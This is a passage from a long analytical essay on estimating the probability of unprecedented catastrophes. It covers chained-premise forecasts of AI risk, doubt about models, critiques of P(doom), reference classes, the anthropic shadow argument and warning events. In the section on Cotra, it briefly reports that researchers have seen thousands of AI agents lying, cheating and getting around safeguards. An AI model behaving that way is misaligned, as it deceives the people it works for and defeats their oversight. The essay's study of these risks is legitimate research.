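Even Silver's 2% may have been reasonable. The reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* attributes his mistake to the 50% he gave each of the last two stages. If the combined probability of those two should have been about 75%, and 2% was right at the start, then the combined probability of the first four should have been about 3%, not the 6% he gave them. Correcting the late stages of a chain therefore does not necessarily raise the overall probability.

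The superforecasters' answers look like a mild case of the fallacy. They gave a 1% chance that all six of Carlsmith's premises were true, five times the product of their separate answers. Some of that gap may come from multiplying medians, which need not give the median of the individual products. But a preference for middling numbers doesn't easily explain their 5% for the fifth premise. If that estimate was too low, they may have failed to imagine how badly things would already be going in a world where AI had done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power.

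*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many *alternative* routes can cause the opposite mistake. Someone who thinks of ten independent routes to catastrophe, and gives each 5% because anything lower feels overconfident, will put the overall risk at about 40%.

A forecaster also has to decide how far to trust a finished chain, and that decision can matter more than any of the steps. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), a blogger combined eleven claims about AI to get a 42% chance of disaster, then lowered it to 17% by giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters, whose estimate was 0.88%. A year earlier, the same chain had given 37.5%, but the blogger had discounted it so heavily that the final estimate was 3.38%. The final estimate rose fivefold mostly because the blogger trusted the chain more.

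### When the model itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what doubt about an argument should do to a very small number. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may not be. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

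P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The second term of the formula is then one in a million. The first term is still about one in a billion, so the total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

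If anything, 1 in 1,000 is too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 1 to 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

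The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York shows how easily such errors could matter. Physicists had used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth by creating "strange matter" at less than 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected limit was even lower, below one in a trillion, so an argument can contain an error and still reach a true conclusion.

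The smaller an estimated probability is, the more easily a flaw in the argument behind it can make it far too low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if the argument had only a one in a trillion chance of being wrong, and a wrong argument meant only a one in a trillion chance of disaster, the overall chance of disaster would be 10⁻²⁴, which is ten thousand trillion times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

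A conclusion is more secure when several independent arguments support it, because it can be wrong only if all of them fail. The physicists who studied that collider argued that any black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, the holes should keep their electric charge, and similar charged holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible harm. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars showed that the holes would grow too slowly to matter.

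Doubt about the model raises estimates close to zero, but it can move a moderate estimate either way. Suppose Carlsmith's argument has a 30% chance of being badly flawed. If the risk in that case is 0.1%, his 5% estimate falls to about 3.5%, and if it is 10%, his estimate rises to 6.5%. The proportional change can be much larger for a sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of a long list of steps and gets 0.001%. If there is a 10% chance that the list leaves out something important, and a 1% risk if it does, the estimate rises to about 0.1%, a hundred times higher. The same applies to very small estimates based on the historical record, since they also rely on a model, such as one that assumes a constant yearly risk.

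The weakest part of the formula is the estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what this risk is for the Geneva collider. A sceptic will probably estimate it from a base rate, and a worried forecaster from another causal argument. In the sceptic's example, lowering that estimate from 1% to 0.01% cuts the final answer from 0.1% to about 0.002%.

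## The case that neither method yields a usable number

Some critics conclude that neither the historical record nor a causal argument can give a number that anyone should act on, at least for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this case against forecasts of human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not object to forecasting extinction as research, and they think the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They also do not deny that a one-off event can have a probability. On that question they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander (2024), who argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that numbers are clearer than words. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might want to act differently in the two cases.

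The objection is to governments basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore them. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly burdens people who never agreed to it, so it owes them a justification. If that justification is a forecaster's estimate of 10%, the forecaster has to be able to explain the estimate.

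### Induction, deduction and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Induction, or the outside view, estimates risk from past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's choice of past data might change the estimate by about 20%, which is good enough for setting premiums. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. They accept that no reference class is perfect and that AI differs from wars and elections only in degree, but they think the difference is too large for a count of past cases to give a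 number.

Deduction requires a reliable theory. Astronomers have one for asteroids. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of recorded small ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. No such theory exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI. Carlsmith's argument from six premises has the form of a deduction, but the probabilities he multiplies are all judgements.

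That leaves judgement, which varies widely. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the middle half of the superforecasters ranged from nearly zero to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at ordinary questions carries over to questions like this, so a better track record may not show whom to trust. For example, few people would start preparing for aliens to land within a year because someone with an excellent record on elections predicted it.

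They also argue that a track record can't reveal whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The difference affects only about one question in a hundred, and luck on the others outweighs it. It would take around a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to give the more accurate forecaster a 95% chance of getting the better score.

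Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of exaggeration undetectable. Their totals are so high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the more sensitive rule. A quicker test would be to collect 300 unrelated questions to which a forecaster had answered 1%. About three of the events should happen, and if none did, the rule of three would suggest that the forecaster's estimates were too high. However, this test could not distinguish a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a million. Passing it would also prove little about AI forecasts, because a good record on one kind of question, such as elections, proves little about a very different kind.

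They also complain that scoring rules encourage high answers. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does better to lean high. But leaning high can be correct. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 60% chance that it is one in a million. Their median estimate is one in a million, but they should use the average, about 0.4%, to decide how much insurance to buy.

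Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as worried people being more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate it, because they think people who want restrictions should carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a law, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and one reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect would make extinction more likely, but that expectation is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event.

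### Belief and plausibility

Instead of giving up on numbers, a forecaster could give more of them. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes this for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity.)

Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. If you had to give the probability of rolling a star, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. But you know of only one star on six faces, so the evidence in favour of a star is 1/6. Lohn calls this the *Belief*. Two faces are blank, so at most four could have stars. The *Plausibility* is therefore 4/6, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. The gap between the two comes from the three faces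 you haven't seen. Once you have seen all six, Belief, Plausibility and probability are equal.

Lohn then applies this to the 2023 study, using probabilities of 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the worried group, which are slightly further apart than the groups' final medians. Nobody had asked the participants how much they thought they didn't know, so Lohn makes up answers that would fit. The last column below adds a different way of turning the same answers into a probability.

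| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Unknown | Plausibility | Probability if the unknown part is ignored | Probability if it is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| Catastrophe, sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Catastrophe, worried group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 25% | 50% |

In this example, the two groups agree about how strong the case for catastrophe is but disagree about how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown. A single probability would not show this, so Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side.

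The last two columns, however, show how much the probability depends on the treatment of the unknown part. Lohn ignores it, dividing the evidence for by the total evidence for and against. Someone else could reasonably split it evenly between the two outcomes. The sceptics would then be at 25% and the worried group at 50%, so a 250-fold gap would become twofold without anybody's evidence changing. Recording ignorance separately is more honest, but anyone who needs a single number still has to decide how to treat that ignorance, which brings back the old disagreement about priors.

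Combining experts' estimates raises the same problem. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another, with independent evidence, is 20% certain. If both count the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%. If both count it as evidence against catastrophe, the combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflicting evidence. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to quantify something unknowable.

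Philosophers have a related idea called *imprecise probability*, which represents a person's opinion by a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. If you know that a coin is fair, every member says 50%. If you know nothing about the coin, the members' answers cover everything from 0 to 100%. Alexander thinks this is unnecessary, because 50% is meant to describe the balance between the outcomes, not the amount of evidence, and anyone who wants to know about the evidence can ask. That is reasonable in conversation, but people often repeat a published estimate without asking.

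### What people do with the numbers

The economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, focuses more on what these forecasts are for than on how people calculate them. People make predictions to start conversations, get attention and build reputations, as well as to make decisions. Even an accurate forecast can be useless for a decision. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They may have got the total exactly right, but they hadn't thought seriously about whether people would compute on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles.

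An estimate of 10% for AI is unhelpful in a similar way, because it doesn't show how the deaths would happen or what might prevent them. It also combines the danger with people's response to it. A forecaster might say 1% because they think AI is fairly safe, or because they expect governments to control it. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about asteroids. If people were sure they could deflect any asteroid, the risk would be close to zero, but someone would still need to deflect them.

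People also interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her estimate was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that word. Even Yudkowsky, who is about as worried as anyone, wishes people would stop quoting these numbers. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he would rather ask them for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

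Harford does see an advantage in also forecasting smaller disasters. A new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance of AI causing losses that range from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters put the chance of the largest loss at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can build a track record. But going from a thousand deaths to a billion still requires extrapolating well beyond the data, as the studies of war deaths did.

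### Deciding without an agreed number

The usual reply is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody states it. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion and can halve the risk for $10 billion. The measure is worth the money if the risk is above 0.02%. A government that turns it down acts as though the risk is lower than that, or as though the measure wouldn't work. If the price is $1 trillion, the threshold rises to 2%.

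This reply is correct, but it doesn't require a precise probability. The sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% are both above 0.02%, so on these assumptions both groups should support the cheap measure, and they differ only on the expensive one.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that governments already pay for pandemic preparedness without first agreeing on the probability of the next pandemic. Institutions in this position fund several approaches at once, start with cheap, reversible steps, and spend more as they pass observable milestones. This is good advice while cheap steps remain. The critics have less to offer a government deciding whether to do something expensive. A gambler with imprecise probabilities can refuse both sides of a bet, but a government that postpones restrictions on AI allows development to continue.

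The arithmetic can also justify too much. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) isn't sure how worried to be, but argues that if mathematicians could reduce the risk by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Nobody knows whether they could, but even a reduction a thousand times smaller would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, enough to justify funding a small research institute. However, the same calculation would support almost any project that somebody could connect to human extinction, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe.

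### Evidence that arrives too slowly

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, accepts more of the critics' case than most people who worry about AI do. Cotra compares science to a court that refuses to hear rumours, even though some are true. The strict rules make science slow. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. But the rules also let people with different priors agree on the strongest evidence. Cotra suspects that if governments relaxed the rules, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

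Cotra also thinks there is a serious chance that following these rules will get everyone killed, because AI is changing faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a randomised trial in which AI tools from early that year seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of doing their normal tasks without AI.

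Cotra still hopes that a scientific consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards will form in time. Researchers have already seen thousands of examples of AI agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards, and faster progress in AI also gives them more to study. This is a reason to invest in the research, but governments would still have to decide what to do if the consensus comes late. Strict standards of evidence protect people from bad policies based on speculation, but how much harm they do depends on how quickly the danger grows, one of the points the two camps dispute.

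### What the two camps would still disagree about

If the critics are right, the sceptics' 0.12% is no better supported than the worried group's 20%. Rejecting both numbers would not justify treating the risk as close to zero.

New evidence might not bring the camps together either. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes a hypothetical AI system that discovers many unknown security flaws. One person concludes that AI is getting too powerful to control and raises their estimate of the risk. Another expects the shock to make governments regulate AI in time and lowers theirs. They agree on what happened but not on the likelihood ratios, which earlier calculations about priors assumed both sides would share.

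The essay's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave people's priors intact is too strong. The Cosmos Institute makes a similar mistake when it claims that no outcome could settle whether 95% or 50% is right. If both are forecasts of extinction by 2100, and humanity is still here in 2101, the evidence favours the 50% forecast by a factor of ten. The main problem is that this evidence comes after the decisions that depend on it.

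The two groups would also still disagree about causal questions, such as whether people could contain an AI system that had already done a trillion dollars of damage. They can argue about that without estimating the probability of extinction, and their answers would affect whether they thought an expensive measure was worthwhile.

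## What a record without catastrophes can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no new technology has yet killed a tenth of humanity. Sceptics treat this as evidence of safety. More worried people tend to answer that the sceptics are counting the wrong cases, that nobody would be alive to look back on a worse record, or that the dangers have grown. The second reply is the cleverest but is mostly wrong, while the other two are harder to dismiss.

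### Which past cases count

The Victorian logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people but helped nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis who is deciding whether to move there can get opposite answers from these two statistics, even if both are accurate. He could look at English people with tuberculosis who had already moved, but there might be only a handful. If he counts only those who, like him, are fifty years old and drink heavily, the group will resemble him more but be even smaller. With enough details, he will be the only person left in the group and have no record to consult.

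The probability assigned to an event can depend on which class of events it is placed in, which philosophers call the *reference class problem*. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, advised people to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works for an insurer with millions of customers but helps less with catastrophes, because even the broad classes contain few events or none.

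In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects the main rivals to the frequency definition of probability as well, or at least the versions that give any guidance about what to believe. Part of his answer is that an event has a probability only given some description of the case. The patient's chance of benefiting can be 10% given that he is English and 90% given that he has tuberculosis, without contradiction. But Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell the patient which number to use when deciding whether to buy a ticket.

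According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), someone who makes thousands of predictions can use purely statistical tools to keep the problem small across the whole set, though these tools can't solve it for any single prediction. They therefore can't solve it for someone forecasting human extinction, who has only one prediction to make.

Venn's patient would probably trust the figure for tuberculosis, because a warm climate might well affect the lungs but is unlikely to affect English people differently from anyone else. This is a judgement about causes, and a forecaster who takes the outside view needs some knowledge of mechanisms even to choose a reference class. People who disagree about the mechanisms will often choose different classes.

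The right reference class may also become clear only afterwards. *Multitudinous outside views* gives the example of the American response to COVID-19. An index built on earlier data left out the ways politics could go wrong. A libertarian might later say that the right class was the past failures of American institutions, and a Democrat might point to what Donald Trump had been doing to the government. A forecaster in 2019 could not have known from either explanation which class to use.

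### Reference class tennis

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of sudden jumps to faster economic growth, and suggests that machine intelligence could bring another. By his estimates, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years, while the modern economy doubles about every 15 years. He extrapolates to a new era in which the economy would double every week or two.

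Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, complained about how people used such comparisons. One contributor to the forum LessWrong had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson had put the same event in a class of growth jumps, all of which had happened. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the moment when human design took over from evolution. In that class, people who expect things to carry on roughly as before end up looking absurdly cautious.

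He called this *reference class tennis*. Whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that the event was obviously similar to their examples and different from everyone else's. He suspected that in such cases people look for a class that supports what they already believe, then present the result as an outside view.

Hanson replied that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He thought an inside view differed from an outside view only in degree, relying on less familiar concepts and longer chains of inference where an outside view relies on simple, visible features that have proved useful before. He wanted to know how well concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" had worked for other people who used them to make predictions. Yudkowsky wanted to list the past events without their labels and ask how much one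 could learn from them about the new one.

Both are reasonable tests, and Hanson's own class does not do especially well on Yudkowsky's. It has three jumps, and the quantity that doubles is brain size in the first era, population in the next two and economic output in the last. The doubling time shrank by a factor of about 150 at the first jump, 270 at the second and 60 at the third. If the next jump matched the third, a doubling time of 15 years would shrink to about three months, not a week or two. Predicting another jump is safer than predicting its size. *Multitudinous outside views* guesses that Hanson would put AI in a different class, among supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment.

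Some reference classes are better than others. Other curriculum teams, for example, were a good guide to how Kahneman's own team would fare. But the estimated probability of an unprecedented catastrophe depends heavily on the class chosen, so a forecaster who tries only one hides most of the uncertainty.

### Can survivors learn from having survived?

Even when everyone agrees on the reference class, some argue that the record must understate the risk, because only survivors can read it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the best-known version of this argument.

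Suppose 2,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption over a million years, and people survive only one eruption in ten. About 1,000 planets have no eruption, and people survive on about 100 of the others. People can then study the past on about 1,100 planets, but they find an eruption on only 100 of these, or 1 in 11. If they take 1 in 11 as the risk, they underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

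The error grows as the event becomes deadlier. If nobody can survive the event, every observer will find a record without one, however high the risk. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity. They called the part of history that nobody could observe the *anthropic shadow*. For example, no geologist will ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the past million years, because such an impact would have wiped out humans or their ancestors.

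Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it doesn't address the problem real survivors face, which is to estimate an unknown risk from what they see. The example only shows what they will see if the risk is 50%.

*Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2025) makes a similar distinction with revolvers. If you know that every revolver has bullets in half its chambers, you learn nothing new about your gun when you pull the trigger and it doesn't fire. But if each revolver is either full or empty, you learn that yours is empty. This is true whether you pointed it at your head or at the ground.

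To apply this to volcanoes, suppose there are two kinds of planet, a dangerous kind with a 50% chance of an eruption and a calm kind with a 10% chance. As before, people survive one eruption in ten.

| What happens in a million years | 1,000 dangerous planets | 1,000 calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| An eruption that some people survive | 50 | 10 |
| An eruption that kills everyone | 450 | 90 |

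People who find no eruption in their past are on a dangerous planet in 500 cases out of 1,400, or about 36%. They started at 50%, so finding no eruption makes them more confident that they are safe, by the same amount as if eruptions were harmless. People who do find an eruption are on a dangerous planet by odds of 50 to 10, or five to one. Harmless eruptions would give the same odds, 500 to 100, because the deaths remove nine-tenths of the erupting planets from both the dangerous and the safe group.

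The shadow still appears in the table, because survivors on dangerous planets see misleadingly few eruptions. But dangerous planets also have fewer survivors than calm ones, 550 against 910, so being alive is evidence of a calm planet. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, and he thinks Ćirković and colleagues accounted only for the first.

Thomas also describes two people, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, who study the same record of eruptions on Earth. Jill would have been alive to see a fatal eruption there, but Jack would not. Jill can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare, and it is hard to see why Jack can't do the same, since he knows the same facts.

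Comparing a record without catastrophes to survivorship bias is misleading, because nobody selected Earth for having survived. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from their ages, because they were chosen for having reached 100. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be excellent evidence that the diet helps.

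Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier, and showed why it matters for decisions. Suppose that one gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one without knowing which it is, pull the trigger and survive. You then have to play again with either gun. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. If survivors learned nothing from surviving, you would have no reason to prefer either gun.

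Several people who defended the anthropic shadow later changed their minds. Jonas Moss argued in a comment on Crisford's essay that survivors must use a different likelihood because they could never have seen the alternative, but then withdrew the argument. Commenting on Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Will Howard worried that survivors of a deadly lottery would always see a reassuring record and so take foolish risks. Howard then simulated the lottery, found that ordinary updating gave the best strategy, and dropped the objection.

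### How much of the shadow is left

A little of the effect remains if there are many inhabited planets. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden considered two planets that share an unknown risk of either 50% or 10% per period, and assumed that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who ever lives. Someone whose planet has survived the first period should then give the higher risk a probability of 38.5%, compared with 35.7% if there were only one planet. A complete shadow would leave that probability at 50%. Another commenter, Trammell, attributed the difference to the *doomsday argument*, the argument that we should expect humanity's future to be short because otherwise we would be living unusually early in its history.

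The full anthropic shadow returns only if you compare yourself solely with people at the same point in their planet's history, as if you were certain to be alive now and only which planet you live on was left to chance. Crisford points out that nobody knows what "the same point" would mean for aliens. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), which studies what life on Earth implies about life elsewhere, finds that the choice of comparison group makes no important difference if the group is large enough. By that standard, an argument that works only with a very narrow group looks fragile.

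*Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology*, by Reed, still defends the anthropic shadow. It draws a parallel with the argument that God must have designed the universe because it suits life so well. A common reply to that argument is that if there are many universes, some will suit life by chance, and living things will find themselves in those. Reed argues that anyone who accepts this reply should also stop inferring from the absence of a nuclear catastrophe that the risk was low. But many worlds explain only why someone survives somewhere. You also know that your own world survived, which is more probable if the risk is low. In Finnveden's example of two planets, most of the evidence from survival remained even though both planets had the same risk.

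In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) estimates that the anthropic shadow shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred in most plausible cases. Turchin also warns that some natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action could set it off. If Thomas is right, the estimate has no basis, and anyone worried about an overdue catastrophe would need evidence from geology or climate science.

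The long survival of *Homo sapiens* therefore still counts fully as evidence about natural risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested whether the time needed for intelligent observers to evolve might weaken their limit. Thomas argues that the limit needs no correction, because humanity survived that long period of evolution too. He applies the same reasoning to vacuum collapse, a natural disaster that would destroy the planet and everything near it. Tegmark and Bostrom had avoided using the Earth's survival as direct evidence, and concluded that such events come at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas finds that using it directly raises this minimum to 4.5 billion years.

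Even someone who rejects all this should expect little distortion for disasters that leave most people alive. In the formula that Ćirković and colleagues use, the error is a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q, where P is the chance of the event and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. With P at 1%, the factor is 9.9 if humanity has a 10% chance of surviving, 1.1 if it has a 90% chance, and 1, meaning no error, if survival is certain. A nuclear attack on a city would leave billions of witnesses, so the absence of such an attack since 1945 is ordinary evidence on either view.

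### When the danger changes

The clean record is a good guide to the present only if the risk has stayed about the same. Laplace's rule and the formulas for the survival of a species both assume that it has. The biologist Leigh Van Valen made a similar assumption about natural extinction in 1973, when he proposed a law of constant extinction, under which a group of related species is no more likely to die out because it is old. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (Žliobaitė, 2024) describes a simple way to test the law and applies it to fossils of even-toed hoofed mammals.

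Nobody has proposed a law that would keep nuclear risk constant, and arsenals, alliances, warning systems and the people in charge of them have changed repeatedly since 1945. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought humanity was living through its "most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill (2020) quotes him in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* but doubts that the present is unusually influential. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that MacAskill's definition of "influential" is ambiguous and criticises his two main arguments. A time can be influential without being dangerous, but someone who agrees with Parfit about the danger has a good reason not to estimate today's risk from the record of safer centuries.

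If the annual risk of catastrophe has doubled every ten years, it was half its present level ten years ago, a quarter twenty years ago, and so on. However far back the record goes, the past risk adds up to no more than about 14 years at today's level (ten divided by the natural logarithm of 2). A 200,000-year record without a catastrophe would then be no better evidence about the present risk than 14 years without one would be if the risk had been constant.

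Dividing three by the number of equivalent years, as in the rule of three, gives an approximate 95% upper bound on today's risk. For the 81 years without nuclear use, the bound depends almost entirely on the assumed trend:

| Assumed trend since 1945 | Equivalent years at today's risk | Upper bound on today's annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk has halved every ten years | 3,900 | 0.08% |
| Risk has been constant | 81 | 3.7% |
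| Risk has doubled every ten years | 14 | about 20% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 250, although both use the same 81 years. A record with no events cannot show which row is right, because it has no dates from which to infer a trend. A forecaster has to get the trend from somewhere else, usually from an argument about causes. If the risk doubles every ten years, the next ten years would be as dangerous as the entire past, so having survived so far would be little comfort.

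Sceptics can also argue that deterrence has matured and that governments have learned from early mistakes. If so, the quiet decades are even better evidence of low risk than a simple count suggests. But both sceptics and those who are worried have to defend their claims.

### How long quiet years take to persuade

Now suppose that both sides agree that the risk is constant, but one puts it at 1% a year and the other at 0.01%. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% on the first view and 99.99% on the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, so each quiet year shifts the odds by about 1% towards the lower figure. These shifts compound, so a tenfold shift takes about 231 years (1.01²³¹ ≈ 10). The 81 years since 1945 would shift the odds by a factor of only 2.2.

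People are rarely certain of one figure. A worried forecaster might start out 90% confident that the true annual rate is 1%, and a sceptic 90% confident that it is 0.01%, with each giving the other's figure the remaining 10%. After 81 years without a catastrophe, the worried forecaster is still 80% confident in the higher rate, while the sceptic's confidence in it has dropped from 10% to just under 5%. The worried forecaster's estimate of the risk for the coming year has fallen from 0.90% to 0.80%, and the sceptic's from 0.11% to 0.06%. Both have updated correctly, yet the worried forecaster's estimate is now 14 times the sceptic's, up from 8 times. It would take about 440 years without a catastrophe for the worried forecaster to become as doubtful about the higher rate as the sceptic was at the start.

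If the true rate is 1% a year, the chance of going 231 years without a catastrophe is only about 10%. A single catastrophe would shift the odds a hundredfold towards the higher rate, and 463 years without one would shift them equally far towards the lower rate. So if the worried forecaster is right, the sceptic will most likely learn this from the catastrophe itself, unless it is extinction, which would leave nobody to learn it.

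The number of years without a catastrophe needed to shift the odds between two estimates tenfold is roughly 2.3 divided by the difference between their annual rates, so smaller estimates require a longer record. Spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, the 20% and 0.12% estimates from the 2023 study of AI risk come to about 0.29% and 0.0016% a year, and a tenfold shift would take about 800 years. However the risk is distributed over the period, the probability of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe is 80% on one estimate and 99.88% on the other, so reaching it safely would shift the odds between them by a factor of only 1.25.

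If the only evidence were that the catastrophe had not happened yet, the two sides would disagree for centuries, even if they were open-minded and agreed about how to interpret every piece of evidence. The dispute would therefore not be settled in time for anyone who has to make a decision this century.

### Why warning events are more informative

Forecasters can learn faster by watching for events that should be more common than the catastrophe. Before the loss of *Challenger*, for example, engineers had found hot-gas damage to the booster seals on earlier flights that landed safely.

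Suppose the worried forecaster expects a serious warning event in 20% of years and thinks 1 in 20 of them will turn into a catastrophe, which gives the annual risk of 1%. The sceptic expects a warning event in only 1% of years and thinks 1 in 100 will turn into a catastrophe, which gives 0.01%. The worried forecaster then gives a year without any warning event a probability of 80%, and the sceptic gives it 99%. About 11 such years, rather than 231, would shift the odds tenfold towards the sceptic, and one warning event would shift them about twentyfold towards the worried forecaster.

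Warning events also leave people alive to record them, so even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow argument can count them. If there are enough of them, they can show whether the danger is rising or falling, which a catastrophe count that stays at zero can't.

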